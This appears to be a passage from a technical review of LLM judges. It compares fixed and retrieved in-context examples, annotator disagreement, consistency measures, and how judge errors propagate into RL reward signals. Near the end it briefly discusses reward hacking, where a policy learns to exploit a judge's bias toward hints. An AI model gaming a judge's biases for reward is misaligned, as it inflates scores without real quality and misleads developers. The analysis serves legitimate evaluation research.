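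The table shows GPT-4o's results, and lower scores are better. For sarcasm and paraphrase, the spread score is the average number of steps on the scale that the predicted labels would have to move to match the real spread. For the other two tasks, it is the sum of the differences between the predicted and real shares of each label. The individual score is the average size of the error as a fraction of the scale for sarcasm and paraphrase, and the proportion of wrong labels for the other two tasks.

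| Task | Possible labels | Spread, similar examples | Spread, examples balanced by label | Individual, similar examples | Individual, examples balanced by label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply sarcastic? | 1 to 6 | 0.840 | 0.792 | 0.175 | 0.172 |
| Is the reply ironic? | Yes or no | 0.466 | 0.469 | 0.294 | 0.300 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | −5 to 5 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
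| Does one sentence follow from another? | Several categories | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The researchers ran the same tests with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B. Across the three models, judges predicted the spread better with examples balanced by label in 8 of 12 comparisons, and predicted individual labels better with similar examples in 8 of 12. Most of the gaps are small, and the last two tasks have only 50 test cases each.

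The two larger tests are more informative. On sarcasm, with 704 cases, balancing by label improved the spread with all three models. On irony, with 3,756 cases in nine languages, similar examples did better with all three models on both measures. However, Claude and Llama made more errors on irony than always choosing the most common label would (31.6%), so their improvement is weak evidence for retrieval. Ignatev and colleagues attribute the high error rates to the models' poor support for some of the languages.

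The annotators' habits partly explain the pattern. One person who rated paraphrases used 0 much more often than the others, even across unrelated questions. The models reproduced this habit, particularly when the examples were balanced by label. Ten nearest neighbours might not reveal it, but they can show how the same person labelled similar cases. On paraphrases, the annotators' own explanations also helped GPT-4o, reducing its distance from the real spread from 1.25 to 1.12 with balanced examples.

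The Opt-ICL system (2025) also puts a rater's own training labels in the prompt. A developer may not need to choose among those labels if they all fit. The irony dataset averages about 120 training labels per annotator, each for a short exchange on social media, and a modern model's prompt could hold all of one annotator's examples. The choice between similar and balanced examples matters more when each case is a long conversation or when one expert has labelled thousands of cases.

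None of the four tasks is about morality. People may disagree about whether a remark is sarcastic because they notice different cues, but they may disagree about whether to keep a confidence because they value loyalty differently. The same examples may therefore be less informative about a person's moral views.

### Examples that people disputed

Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, worked on labels closer to moral judgment. Their three datasets cover hate speech in tweets about Brexit, offensive language in tweets about American politics and Covid-19, and abuse in conversations with chatbots. They tested four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with one example for each of the two labels, and they chose the examples in three ways:

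- Similarity: the stored texts most like the new one, by shared words or by embedding.
- Disagreement: the stored texts that divided annotators most. The measure is entropy, $H = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.97 for a vote of three to two. This ranking ignores the new case, so it gives a fixed set apart from ties.
- Both: the software first finds similar texts and then takes the most disputed of them.

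The combined method worked best when the model had to predict each annotator's label or the vote proportions. When it had to predict the majority label, the methods did about equally well. Disputed examples alone gave inconsistent results, perhaps because they were too ambiguous to learn from. Searching by shared words worked better than searching by embedding.

These comparisons tell a developer which examples to prefer, but not that examples are worth having. Muscato and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and real spreads with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. On hate speech, the best result for DeepSeek 7B was 0.19 both with no examples and with similar ones. On offensive language, it was 0.14 with no examples and 0.18 with similar ones. Putting the least disputed examples first improved the scores with examples by only 0.01. (For abuse,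 the reported results of one model without examples and another with them are almost identical line by line, which looks like a copying error.)

On hate speech, changing the instructions helped more than adding examples. Telling DeepSeek to consider the perspectives of Muslim immigrants and people from other backgrounds reduced the divergence from 0.36 to 0.19 without any examples. The instruction didn't help in every test. Models this small may also make poor use of examples, as the two smallest judges did in Ragas's trial.

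### Whose verdict does an example carry?

Every demonstration contains someone's verdict, but the prompt rarely identifies that person. In their trial on justice, Rodionov and colleagues told GPT-4 that "John is a normal American person" and presented the examples as John's answers, though many different crowd workers had written and labelled them. On ETHICS this does little harm, because the workers mostly agreed. On a contested question, different people's verdicts can't be combined into one person's consistent views.

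Retrieval can turn local disagreement into what looks like precedent. Suppose that 60% of reviewers would call a hint like the one about Dana a breach, and that a single reviewer, picked at random, labelled each case in the pool. The chance that at least two of a new case's three nearest neighbours have the minority label, "respects", is

$$0.4^3 + 3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 = 0.352$$

A judge that follows its neighbours would give the minority verdict on about 35% of such cases, and which cases those are would depend on who happened to label the neighbours. A label in an example pool may be one annotator's quick choice, whereas a court's precedent has authority because the court had the power to decide, gave its reasons and could be overruled on appeal.

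If one author picked at random decides how a fixed set treats hints, there is a 40% chance that the author holds the minority view and the judge applies it to every case. Otherwise, the judge never applies it. Retrieval produces a similar number of minority verdicts on average, but scatters them across the cases.

The best argument for retrieval is that similar cases should get similar treatment. A large pool can contain hundreds of people's verdicts on situations that nobody writing eight fixed examples would have thought of. When reviewers agree about one kind of situation, the retrieved examples show the judge that agreement. If reviewers disagree, the prompt can include their conflicting labels, and a capable judge might detect that the case is contested. A developer can also keep separate pools for separate communities, much as Ignatev and colleagues did for separate annotators.

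This argument depends on what counts as similar. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the same problem with fairness research. A well-known principle in that field is that similar people should be treated similarly, but researchers have defined similarity by an arbitrary measure. An embedding is also an arbitrary measure, and a judge that treats the two earlier stories about a partner's phone alike is not being fair.

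The best argument for a fixed set is that people can be held accountable for it. A team can discuss each of eight examples, consult the people whom the judge's labels will affect, and publish the result. Anyone who objects can point to specific examples, and the same examples apply to everyone. Voting on a small set also takes little work. If 25 randomly chosen reviewers vote on how to treat hints, the chance that the minority view wins falls to about 15%, from 40% with a single reviewer. Those 25 reviewers would give 200 labels for eight examples, compared with 25,000 for a pool of 1,000 cases.

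Even with a vote, the main objection remains that a fixed set applies its writers' choice of examples to cases they never considered. Eight examples about friends and colleagues offer little guidance on what a doctor may tell a patient's family, but the judge will apply them anyway. The set also hides dissent, because the 40% who disagreed with the majority have no influence on any label.

When a rule is meant to apply to everyone, a fixed set of examples that a panel has voted on seems easier to defend than the labels of whichever cases are nearest. Retrieval is easier to defend when several people have labelled each stored case and mostly agree, because the labels then reflect more than one person's opinion.

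### What does accuracy mean without an agreed answer?

A judge's accuracy depends on whose labels it has to match. Five annotators labelled each tweet in the offensive-language dataset that Muscato and colleagues used, and all five agreed on 42% of tweets. They split four to one or three to two on the rest. A judge that always gave the majority's label would be 100% accurate by the usual measure, but it would match only 80% of the labels on a tweet split four to one and 60% on a tweet split three to two. Over the whole dataset, it would match between 77% and 88% of individual labels, and no judge that gives one label per tweet could do better.

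Accuracy against the majority can also hide large differences between judges. On the Brexit tweets, DeepSeek had 89.3% accuracy both with the plain prompt and when told to consider several perspectives. A judge that never found hate speech would get the same scores as the plain prompt, since the majority found none in 150 of the 168 test tweets. The predictions from the other prompt were much closer to how the annotators had divided.

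Judges are also poor at recognising which cases people dispute. Ignatev and colleagues found that their models often predicted unanimity on cases that looked simple. In one example, someone recalled the days when a person could live on a few small coins, and another user replied "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators marked the reply as ironic, although the post gives no obvious reason for irony. Hendrycks and colleagues tested three older models on about 1,000 stories that divided Reddit users. The models were less certain about a disputed story than about a clear one between 56% and 69% of the time, where chance is 50%.

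A developer can learn more by reporting results separately for cases where reviewers agreed and cases where they disagreed. Accuracy is a reasonable measure where reviewers agreed. Where they disagreed, the developer can compare the distribution of the judge's answers with that of the reviewers' answers to see whether the judge reflects the disagreement, and measure its agreement with a specific reviewer to see whether it has learned that person's standard.

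The demonstrations could also show how the reviewers split, with a label such as "breaches, by three votes to two", but small models seem unable to use this information. When Muscato and colleagues put the annotators' separate labels or the proportions in the examples and asked for answers in the same form, the models did worse than with majority labels. They often gave every annotator the same label or overused proportions such as 0.9 to 0.1. Ignatev and colleagues avoided this problem by asking a larger model about one reviewer at a time, but this takes a separate call for each reviewer.

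## Does retrieval make a judge's labels more consistent?

Retrieval could make a judge's labels more consistent in some ways and less consistent in others. Two similar cases may get the same label because the judge sees the same examples for both, but rewording one case can bring in different examples and change its label. Trials with fixed, random and closely matched examples give some idea of what to expect, although none of them retrieved nearest neighbours.

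### Five kinds of consistency

Researchers use the word for at least five different things.

| Kind | What changes between the two judgments | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated run | Nothing | Share of runs that give the most common label |
| Order swap | Which of two responses comes first | Share of pairs with the same winner in both orders |
| Rewording | The wording of the case or instructions, but not the meaning | Share of cases that keep their label |
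| Similar cases | Details that should not affect the label | Share of such pairs with the same label |
| Different judges | The judge model | Cohen's kappa |

Researchers often measure a judge's consistency over repeated runs by its flip rate, the share of runs that depart from the most common label. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but the medians were only 4% and 6%, so a minority of difficult pairs produced most of the flips. Yagubyan also shuffled the two answers between runs, so the average includes flips caused by any preference for one position. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) kept the order the same over ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. One judge had a flip rate of 6% to 8% and the other about 3%.

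A judge can do well on one kind of consistency and badly on another. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open judges repeated 100 comparisons without changing any verdicts, but they changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

To measure the effect of rewording, researchers have to separate it from the judge's ordinary variation. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did this for 25 judges and 880 items. They reworded the instructions and left the case alone, then calculated

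$$\Delta JSS = JSS_{\text{para}} - JSS_{\text{rep}}$$

where JSS is the share of items on which two verdicts match, either across two wordings (para) or across two runs of the same wording (rep). If a judge agrees with itself on 96% of repeated prompts and 90% of reworded ones, rewording has cost 6 points. It cost some agreement on all four of their tasks. The loss was largest when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, about three times the loss on the next most sensitive task.

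There is no standard measure of consistency across similar cases. A developer could collect pairs of cases that reviewers think deserve the same label and count how often the judge gives both cases the same label. The test should also include pairs of similar cases that deserve different labels, because otherwise a judge that gives every case the same label would get a perfect score.

Other studies check whether a judge's verdicts on the same responses are consistent with one another. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B's scores conflicted with its direct comparisons on 23.3% of pairs. In 15.2% of the small sets of responses they tested, the comparisons contradicted one another, for instance by rating A equal to B and B equal to C but A better than C. The coarse five-point scale caused part of the problem. When they asked for finer scores and averaged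 them using the judge's probabilities, conflicts between scores and comparisons fell to 14.9%. In a similar check, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that, on its easier questions, scores and comparisons generally matched less often when judges gave no written reasoning. A judge could pass these tests and still treat two similar users differently.

Different judges often disagree even when each is fairly stable. Yagubyan's two judges chose the same winner for 76% of pairs (kappa 0.51), although both were OpenAI models.

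### Consistent and wrong

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that labels every case "respects" gives the same label on repeated runs and after rewording, however many of its labels are wrong. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o score each response five times on a scale of 1 to 5. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random scores. When they removed the scoring criteria and the reference answer from the prompt, alpha barely changed, from 0.908 to 0.896, but the correlation with human scores fell from 0.666 to 0.487.

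GPT-4o's scores had no variance when it always chose its most probable output, but the average of five varied scores agreed better with human scores. The correlation with human scores was 0.635 for the repeatable scores and 0.666 for the average.

Examples can make a judge steadier whether or not they improve its labels. Suppose that a judge answers "breaches" with probability *p* on each run. Two runs disagree with probability

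$$2p(1-p)$$

which is 0.48 when *p* is 0.6. If good examples raise *p* to 0.9, the figure falls to 0.18. If misleading examples lower *p* to 0.1, it also falls to 0.18. A developer who looks only at repeated runs can't tell these two outcomes apart.

### What fixed and random examples have done

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known result for a fixed set of examples. The team had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each of 80 questions and asked three judges to compare the answers in both orders. They then added three demonstrations with verdicts from GPT-4: a win for the first answer, a win for the second, and a tie. The table shows percentages of pairs, first without the demonstrations and then with them. The remaining verdicts had the wrong format.

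| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8 → 63.7 | 75.0 → 21.2 | 0.0 → 11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2 → 55.0 | 50.0 → 16.2 | 1.2 → 28.7 |
| GPT-4 | 65.0 → 77.5 | 30.0 → 10.0 | 5.0 → 12.5 |

The examples made all three judges more consistent, but GPT-3.5 mostly switched from favouring the first answer to favouring the second. GPT-4's agreement with human verdicts stayed about the same. Zheng and colleagues warn that high consistency may not mean high accuracy and that the examples might introduce new biases. The longer prompt also cost four times as much, so they left the examples out of their main experiments.

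GPT-4's gain in consistency is ten pairs out of 80, and the answers in each pair were unusually close because the same model wrote both. Ties may explain part of the gain, since a judge that declares a tie in both orders counts as consistent, and one of the three demonstrations showed GPT-4 how to declare a tie.

Newer judges are still sensitive to order. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reported that the odds of a different verdict were 4.7 times as high after changing position in the judge's prompt as after adding a neutral note.

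Song, Zheng and colleagues tested repeated runs with many more examples in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024). GPT-4o rated Llama 3's answers to 200 school maths problems on a scale of 1 to 10, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. The researchers drew the examples at random for each problem instead of using a fixed set. GPT-4o had written the ratings and rationales in these examples itself, with no examples in its prompt.

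In an earlier check without examples, nearly half of GPT-4o's ratings changed between two runs. Ratings became more consistent as Song and colleagues added demonstrations with rationales. Consistency hardly improved when they added examples that had only questions and answers, placed before four fully rated demonstrations. Because the added examples lacked both ratings and rationales, the trial can't show which made the difference.

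The rated demonstrations could have helped just by showing GPT-4o which scores were common. Song and colleagues report that the quality of the evaluations also improved, but they measured this by having GPT-4o compare its own evaluations. They also mention that consistency stopped improving in tests with 256 and 512 examples.

### Human judgments of the same scenario

More relevant examples can also make different judges' labels more similar. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied a problem much like Dana's: whether an AI agent reveals private information when it acts for a user, for example by sending a message. Each scenario had two reference responses. In the test set, at least three people marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, and explained their answers.

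Four judges from Google and OpenAI then assessed new responses to the same scenarios, with and without these human annotations in the prompt. The researchers also compared the judges' labels for 30 scenarios with their own carefully checked ones. In this smaller test, the judge assessed one reference response after seeing the annotations of the other. The table gives average kappas, first without annotations and then with them.

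| Comparison | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| One judge with another | 0.47 → 0.71 | 0.25 → 0.44 |
| Judge with the researchers' labels | 0.45 → 0.54 | 0.29 → 0.37 |

All six pairs of judges agreed more on both questions when they had the annotations. If half of the responses leaked, a rise in kappa from 0.47 to 0.71 would mean that two judges went from agreeing on 73.5% of responses to agreeing on 85.5%.

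The judges' agreement with one another on leaks rose by 0.24, while their agreement with the researchers' labels rose by only 0.09. The two tests used different responses, and the second had only 60, so the comparison is rough. But this difference would be expected if the annotations sometimes led several judges to make the same mistake. Accuracy on leaks rose further, to 0.59, when the judges also saw annotations of the response they were assessing. Tamber and colleagues consider this setup less representative, because in practice a judge would label a new response that nobody had annotated.

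Every annotation in this test concerned the same scenario as the new response, so the software didn't have to search for similar cases. The test therefore measured the effect of highly relevant context rather than nearest-neighbour retrieval. It suggests what retrieval might achieve if the pool always held labelled responses to the same prompt, each with several people's explanations. Ordinary neighbours would probably help less. The test also didn't include a fixed set of annotations from other scenarios, which might have produced some of the same gain.

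### What retrieval could change

Retrieval should make little difference when a judge labels the same case twice in a row. If the pool and encoder haven't changed, the judge will normally get the same neighbours in the same prompt, though small variations in computation can still change the label. Neighbours that all have the same label may make the judge steadier by moving *p*, the probability that it gives a particular label, away from one half, while mixed labels may leave *p* close to one half.

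Swapping two responses can change the neighbours if the retrieval key includes both responses in the order shown. A developer can avoid this by retrieving the examples once and using them for both orders.

Retrieval may help most with similar cases, because they will share most of their neighbours and the judge will apply much the same standard to them. Boundary pairs, such as the two stories about a partner's phone, would share neighbours too. With a fixed set, every case gets the same examples, so any difference between two labels must come from the cases themselves or from chance.

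Retrieval may also make different judges agree more often, because several judges can receive the same neighbours from one encoder. If the neighbours' labels are wrong and the judges copy them, the judges will agree on the wrong answer.

Rewording is where retrieval could do the most harm. Suppose that Dana's friend writes "she's been talking to other firms" instead of "she has job interviews elsewhere". The facts are the same, but the embedding changes slightly, and another stored case may become one of the nearest. Let *q* and *q*′ be the vectors of the two wordings, and let *vᵢ* and *vⱼ* be those of two stored cases, all of length 1. The rewording changes the lead of case *i* over case *j* by

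$$(q' - q)\cdot(v_i - v_j) \le \lVert q' - q\rVert \, \lVert v_i - v_j\rVert$$

If the two wordings have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the first length on the right is √0.02, or 0.14. If the stored cases have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, the second length is 1. In the worst case, even a rewording this close to the original could erase a lead of 0.14. Typical changes will be much smaller, because a rewording seldom moves the vector straight towards one stored case and away from another. In the six-case pool from the worked example, the second neighbour led the third by 0.18, so retrieval would still return the same two examples. In a pool of thousands, dozens of cases may be within 0.01 of each other, and even a small change could reorder them.

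New neighbours matter less if they carry the same labels as the old ones. Suppose that a judge follows the majority of three neighbours and that a rewording replaces one of them. The majority changes only if the other two have different labels and the new neighbour's label differs from the old one's. Where 60% of the labels in that part of the pool are "breaches", and the labels are independent, the chance is

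$$(2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4)^2 \approx 0.23$$

Where 90% are "breaches", it is about 0.03. Retrieval should therefore be least stable on the cases that reviewers dispute.

### A test with reworded cases

To test whether retrieval makes a judge's labels more consistent, a developer can reword about 200 cases and compare how often the labels change with retrieved examples and with a fixed set. A brief literature search found no study that has run this test.

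The rewordings have to keep the meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, offers a useful procedure for this. One model rewrote 285 prompts, and two others independently checked that each new version kept the meaning and constraints, read naturally and really differed in wording. The researchers compared results on 262 of the prompts. At that rate, a developer might need about 220 cases to end up with 200.

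For moral cases, a person should also read the rewordings, since replacing "adopted" with "took" changed most people's verdict on the shelter cat. The rewordings should also keep the original tone. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the odds of a different verdict were 18 times as high with a sentiment cue as with a neutral note.

The test then has five steps:

1. Judge each original case twice with the fixed set and twice with its retrieved neighbours, to measure ordinary variation.
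2. Judge the reworded case with the same fixed set.
3. Judge it again with the neighbours of the original wording.
4. Retrieve new neighbours for the reworded case and judge it with those.
5. Record each label and the overlap between the old and new neighbours.

If *N*(*x*) is the set of *k* neighbours for the original wording and *N*(*x*′) the set for the new one, the overlap is

$$O(x) = \frac{|N(x) \cap N(x')|}{k}$$

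An overlap of 1 means all the neighbours stayed, and 0 means none did. The developer should also record whether the majority label among the neighbours changed, because new neighbours with the same labels may have no effect.

The fixed set is needed because rewording a question can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to retrieval. *PSF-Med* (2026) collected 158 cases in which a medical image model changed a yes-or-no answer even though the two questions had an embedding similarity above 0.95. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording test questions lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points.

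The following results are invented to show how to read the test. Each number is a count of changed labels among 200 cases.

| Examples used for the reworded case | Changes on a repeated run | Changes after rewording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Retrieved for the original wording | 6 | 17 | 11 |
| Retrieved for the new wording | 6 | 30 | 24 |

Here, when the examples stay the same, the new wording changes the judge's labels about equally often with either method. Changing the neighbours adds 13 flips, or 6.5% of cases. If 21 cases flip with only one of the two retrieved sets, the standard error of that difference is about 2 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting a difference of two or three points would require a larger test.

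Subtracting the repeated-run changes can mislead if the judge is very unstable. If a judge often disagrees with itself, rewording can't lower its agreement much further, so rewording will seem to do less harm. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results when a judge's agreement with itself is below 90%. In this example it is 97%.

The developer should also compare the changed labels with human labels. If most of the 13 extra flips correct wrong labels, the new wording has helped the software find better examples. If equal numbers go in each direction, accuracy will be the same for both wordings, and the developer will have to compare individual labels to see that the verdict depends on how the user phrased the case.

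## How do errors from fixed and retrieved examples affect a reward signal?

When a judge's scores are used to train another model, the differences between scores matter more than the scores themselves. Examples that make the judge score every response a point too high do little harm, because the best response still scores highest. Retrieval can do more harm if it gives the judge different examples for each response, because these may shift some scores more than others.

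### The three parts of a score

Suppose that a judge scores response *y* to prompt *x* with the example set *S* in its prompt. A simple model of the score is

$$r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(S) + \varepsilon$$

where *q* is the response's true quality, *b*(*S*) is the number of points that the demonstrations add or take away, and ε is the remaining noise. The noise includes variation between runs and mistakes about this particular response. Like the push on the judge's threshold described earlier, *b* is constant with a fixed set and varies with the neighbours under retrieval.

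The gap between two responses to the same prompt is

$$r_1 - r_2 = (q_1 - q_2) + (b_1 - b_2) + (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2)$$

If the judge sees the same demonstrations both times, *b*₁ equals *b*₂ and the middle term disappears. Otherwise it adds to the error. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, τ that of the shift, and ρ the correlation between the two responses' shifts. If the noise is independent for each response and unrelated to the shifts, the variance of the gap is

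$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1 - r_2) = 2\sigma^2 + 2\tau^2(1 - \rho)$$

If the errors are also roughly normal, the better response gets the higher score with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{q_1 - q_2}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + 2\tau^2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The table applies this to an illustrative case in which the true gap is 0.5 points and the neighbour shift has a standard deviation of 0.5.

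| Demonstrations | Noise (σ) | Standard deviation of the gap | Better response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 0.6 | 0.85 | 72% |
| Retrieved for each response, unrelated shifts | 0.6 | 1.10 | 67% |
| Retrieved for each response, unrelated shifts | 0.4 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Retrieved for each response, shifts correlated at 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Retrieved by the prompt alone | 0.4 | 0.57 | 81% |

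If retrieval doesn't make the judge more accurate, retrieving separate neighbours for each response lowers its performance by 5 points. If retrieval cuts the noise from 0.6 to 0.4, separate neighbours cancel the benefit, and the judge does about as well as with the fixed set. If the retrieval key is only the prompt, both responses share the same neighbours and the judge keeps the full benefit.

A key that omits the response may retrieve less useful examples, because the software can't search for a past response with the same fault. That hardly matters in this case, because even if the noise stayed at 0.6, the better response would win 72% of the time with shared neighbours, slightly more often than with separate neighbours and noise of 0.4.

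A key that joins the prompt to the response probably falls between these extremes, since two responses to a long prompt will often retrieve some of the same cases. In general, retrieval gives a more reliable comparison than a fixed set when

$$\sigma_{\text{retrieved}}^2 + \tau^2(1-\rho) < \sigma_{\text{fixed}}^2$$

With unrelated shifts, retrieval would have to cut the noise from 0.6 to below 0.33.

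### Scoring a group of responses

Many training methods sample several responses to each prompt and compare each reward with the group's average. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For a group of *G* responses, it computes the advantage of response *i*, which tells the algorithm how strongly to reinforce it:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

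Adding a constant to every reward shifts the mean by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the advantages don't change. They do change when the shift differs between responses. In the following invented group, the shared examples add 1 point to every score, while the separate neighbours lower the best response's score by 1 point and raise the third response's score by 1 point.

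| Response | True quality | Score, shared examples | Advantage | Score, separate neighbours | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 7 | 8 | 1.34 | 6 | 0.58 |
| Second | 6 | 7 | 0.45 | 6 | 0.58 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | −0.45 | 6 | 0.58 |
| Worst | 4 | 5 | −1.34 | 4 | −1.73 |

With shared examples, training discourages the third response. With separate neighbours, it reinforces that response as strongly as the best one.

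In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem with rubrics. At each training step they randomly removed some of the criteria in each prompt's rubric, usually 30% or 50%. They scored all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, reasoning that scores on different criteria would not be comparable. Retrieving examples using only the prompt follows the same principle, since all responses to a prompt are then judged with the same examples.

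A developer could also choose examples based on the responses but use the same examples to judge every response in a group. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a system that writes criteria after reading all the responses to a prompt, then applies the same list to each one. Similarly, software could find neighbours for every response in the group and show the judge the combined set each time.

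Pairwise labels avoid the problem because the judge reads both responses in one prompt with one set of demonstrations, so a general shift towards generosity doesn't affect which response it prefers. The demonstrations can still make the judge favour one position, as they did with GPT-3.5 in the trial by Zheng and colleagues. Averaging the judge's results over both orders removes a constant position preference if both orders use the same examples.

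Using the same neighbours for every response to a prompt doesn't help when a team compares scores across prompts. If the team keeps every response that scores above 7 as training data, prompts whose neighbours raise scores will contribute too many responses, and prompts whose neighbours lower scores will contribute too few. A fixed set that shifts every score by the same amount avoids this imbalance.

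The cancellation is also less complete when the judge gives only a pass or a fail. A generous shift may then lead the judge to pass every response in a group. If so, all the advantages become zero, and the policy learns nothing from the judge's scores on that prompt.

### When the shift depends on the response

Demonstrations may change how the judge treats a particular kind of response, rather than moving every score by the same amount as the simple model assumes. In the earlier worked example, the fixed set contains one breach, in which the assistant names a friend's illness outright. A judge given this set might treat only outright naming as a breach and score hints too generously. The shift then depends on both the examples and the response, *b*(*S*, *y*), so it doesn't cancel between a response that hints and one that doesn't.

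The main argument against using a fixed set as a source of rewards is that its examples never change, so hints can earn the extra points throughout the training data and the policy can learn to hint. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly defines reward hacking as an increase in the judge's average bias during training, where the judge's score is the sum of the true reward, a bias that depends on the response, and noise.

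With retrieval, the judge may see the pregnancy example for one prompt and penalise hints, then see examples that don't involve hints for the next. The extra reward for hinting varies between prompts, and some of it averages out. If the error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, its average over 100 independent prompts has a standard deviation of 0.05. If a fixed set makes the judge overrate hints by 0.5 points, the average error stays at 0.5 however many prompts are used.

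However, errors from retrieval are unlikely to be independent, because similar prompts retrieve the same cases. If the errors on any two of *n* prompts have a correlation of *c*, the standard deviation of their average is

$$\tau\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)c}{n}}$$

If the errors on 100 prompts each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of their average is 0.17, compared with 0.05 if they were independent. The errors also won't average to zero if the reviewers who labelled the pool were generally lenient about hints.

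Errors on several responses to one prompt can cluster strongly. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied about 25,000 groups of eight answers to maths questions, scored by simple rule-based checkers. The errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight answers gave about as much information as 1.7 independent answers would. Some of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the question, which is the same for all eight answers. A language-model judge might show a different pattern, but a developer shouldn't expect sampling more responses to remove its errors.

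### How much random error can training tolerate?

Most studies of noisy rewards use maths or code, where researchers can check the noisy reward against the right answer. These studies show how much error in the reward a policy can withstand during training. None of them includes a policy trained on labels from a judge with retrieved examples, so they don't show how much error retrieval would cause.

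With pass-or-fail rewards, a correct response earns an average of 1 − FNR, where FNR is the share of correct responses that the judge rejects. A wrong response earns an average of FPR, the share of wrong responses that it accepts. The gap between them is

$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, uses this quantity, *J*, to connect much of the work on random error. Theory predicts that random errors slow learning when *J* is positive, leave the policy to drift when it is zero and make the policy worse when it is negative. Experiments on code in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) were consistent with this prediction. At a *J* of 0.3, though, the policy solved slightly fewer problems when most errors were false passes (14.6%) than when most were false failures (16.0%). It solved 20.8% without noise.

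Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, provide the evidence most relevant to shared neighbours. They trained models to write short programs, with the share of tests passed as the reward, and reversed some of the test results. In one condition they reversed the results for all of a prompt's responses together, and in another they decided separately for each response whether to reverse them. The table gives the models' final scores on 90 new problems.

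| Results reversed at a 10% rate | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All of a prompt's responses together | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| Each response separately | 0.863 | 0.835 |

Errors shared by a group did almost no damage, while separate errors at the same rate cost 2 to 5 points. The algebra suggests a reason. Reversing every reward in a group changes the sign of all its advantages, so on average 90% of the original signal remains and 10% points the wrong way:

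$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = 0.9A - 0.1A = 0.8A$$

The signal is weaker, but the expected ranking of the responses is the same. Separate reversals can scramble the ranking within a group.

The result supports retrieving examples by the prompt alone, though the separate-error results come from two runs with Qwen and one with GLM. Plesner and colleagues also redrew the errors each time a prompt came up, whereas a retriever returns the same neighbours until the pool or encoder changes. A shared shift should still do less harm than a shared reversal, because it leaves the score differences between responses unchanged.

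Qwen's average score stayed within 1 point of the clean result at shared error rates up to 20%, was about 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss at that rate could be larger than 1 point.

Some models tolerate reward errors better than others. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on a fixed share of maths questions. With 40% of rewards reversed, Qwen2.5 7B still scored 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% with no rewards reversed, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

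Some claims of robustness may also be too strong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that earlier results looked good mainly because many supposedly wrong labels were correct. In its experiments, training on labels drawn from the model's own wrong answers and verified to be wrong lowered accuracy on five maths tests by 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and by 9.8 points with 100%. Unlike random reversals, these errors follow a pattern, and a judge could make similar errors if it shares the policy's misconceptions.

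Developers can partly correct for random error if they know its rate. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports gains of up to 6.7 points in maths from correcting for false-pass and false-failure rates. A single pair of rates suits fixed examples better than retrieved ones, because a judge with retrieved examples may accept too many answers in one part of the pool and reject too many in another.

### Errors that training can exploit

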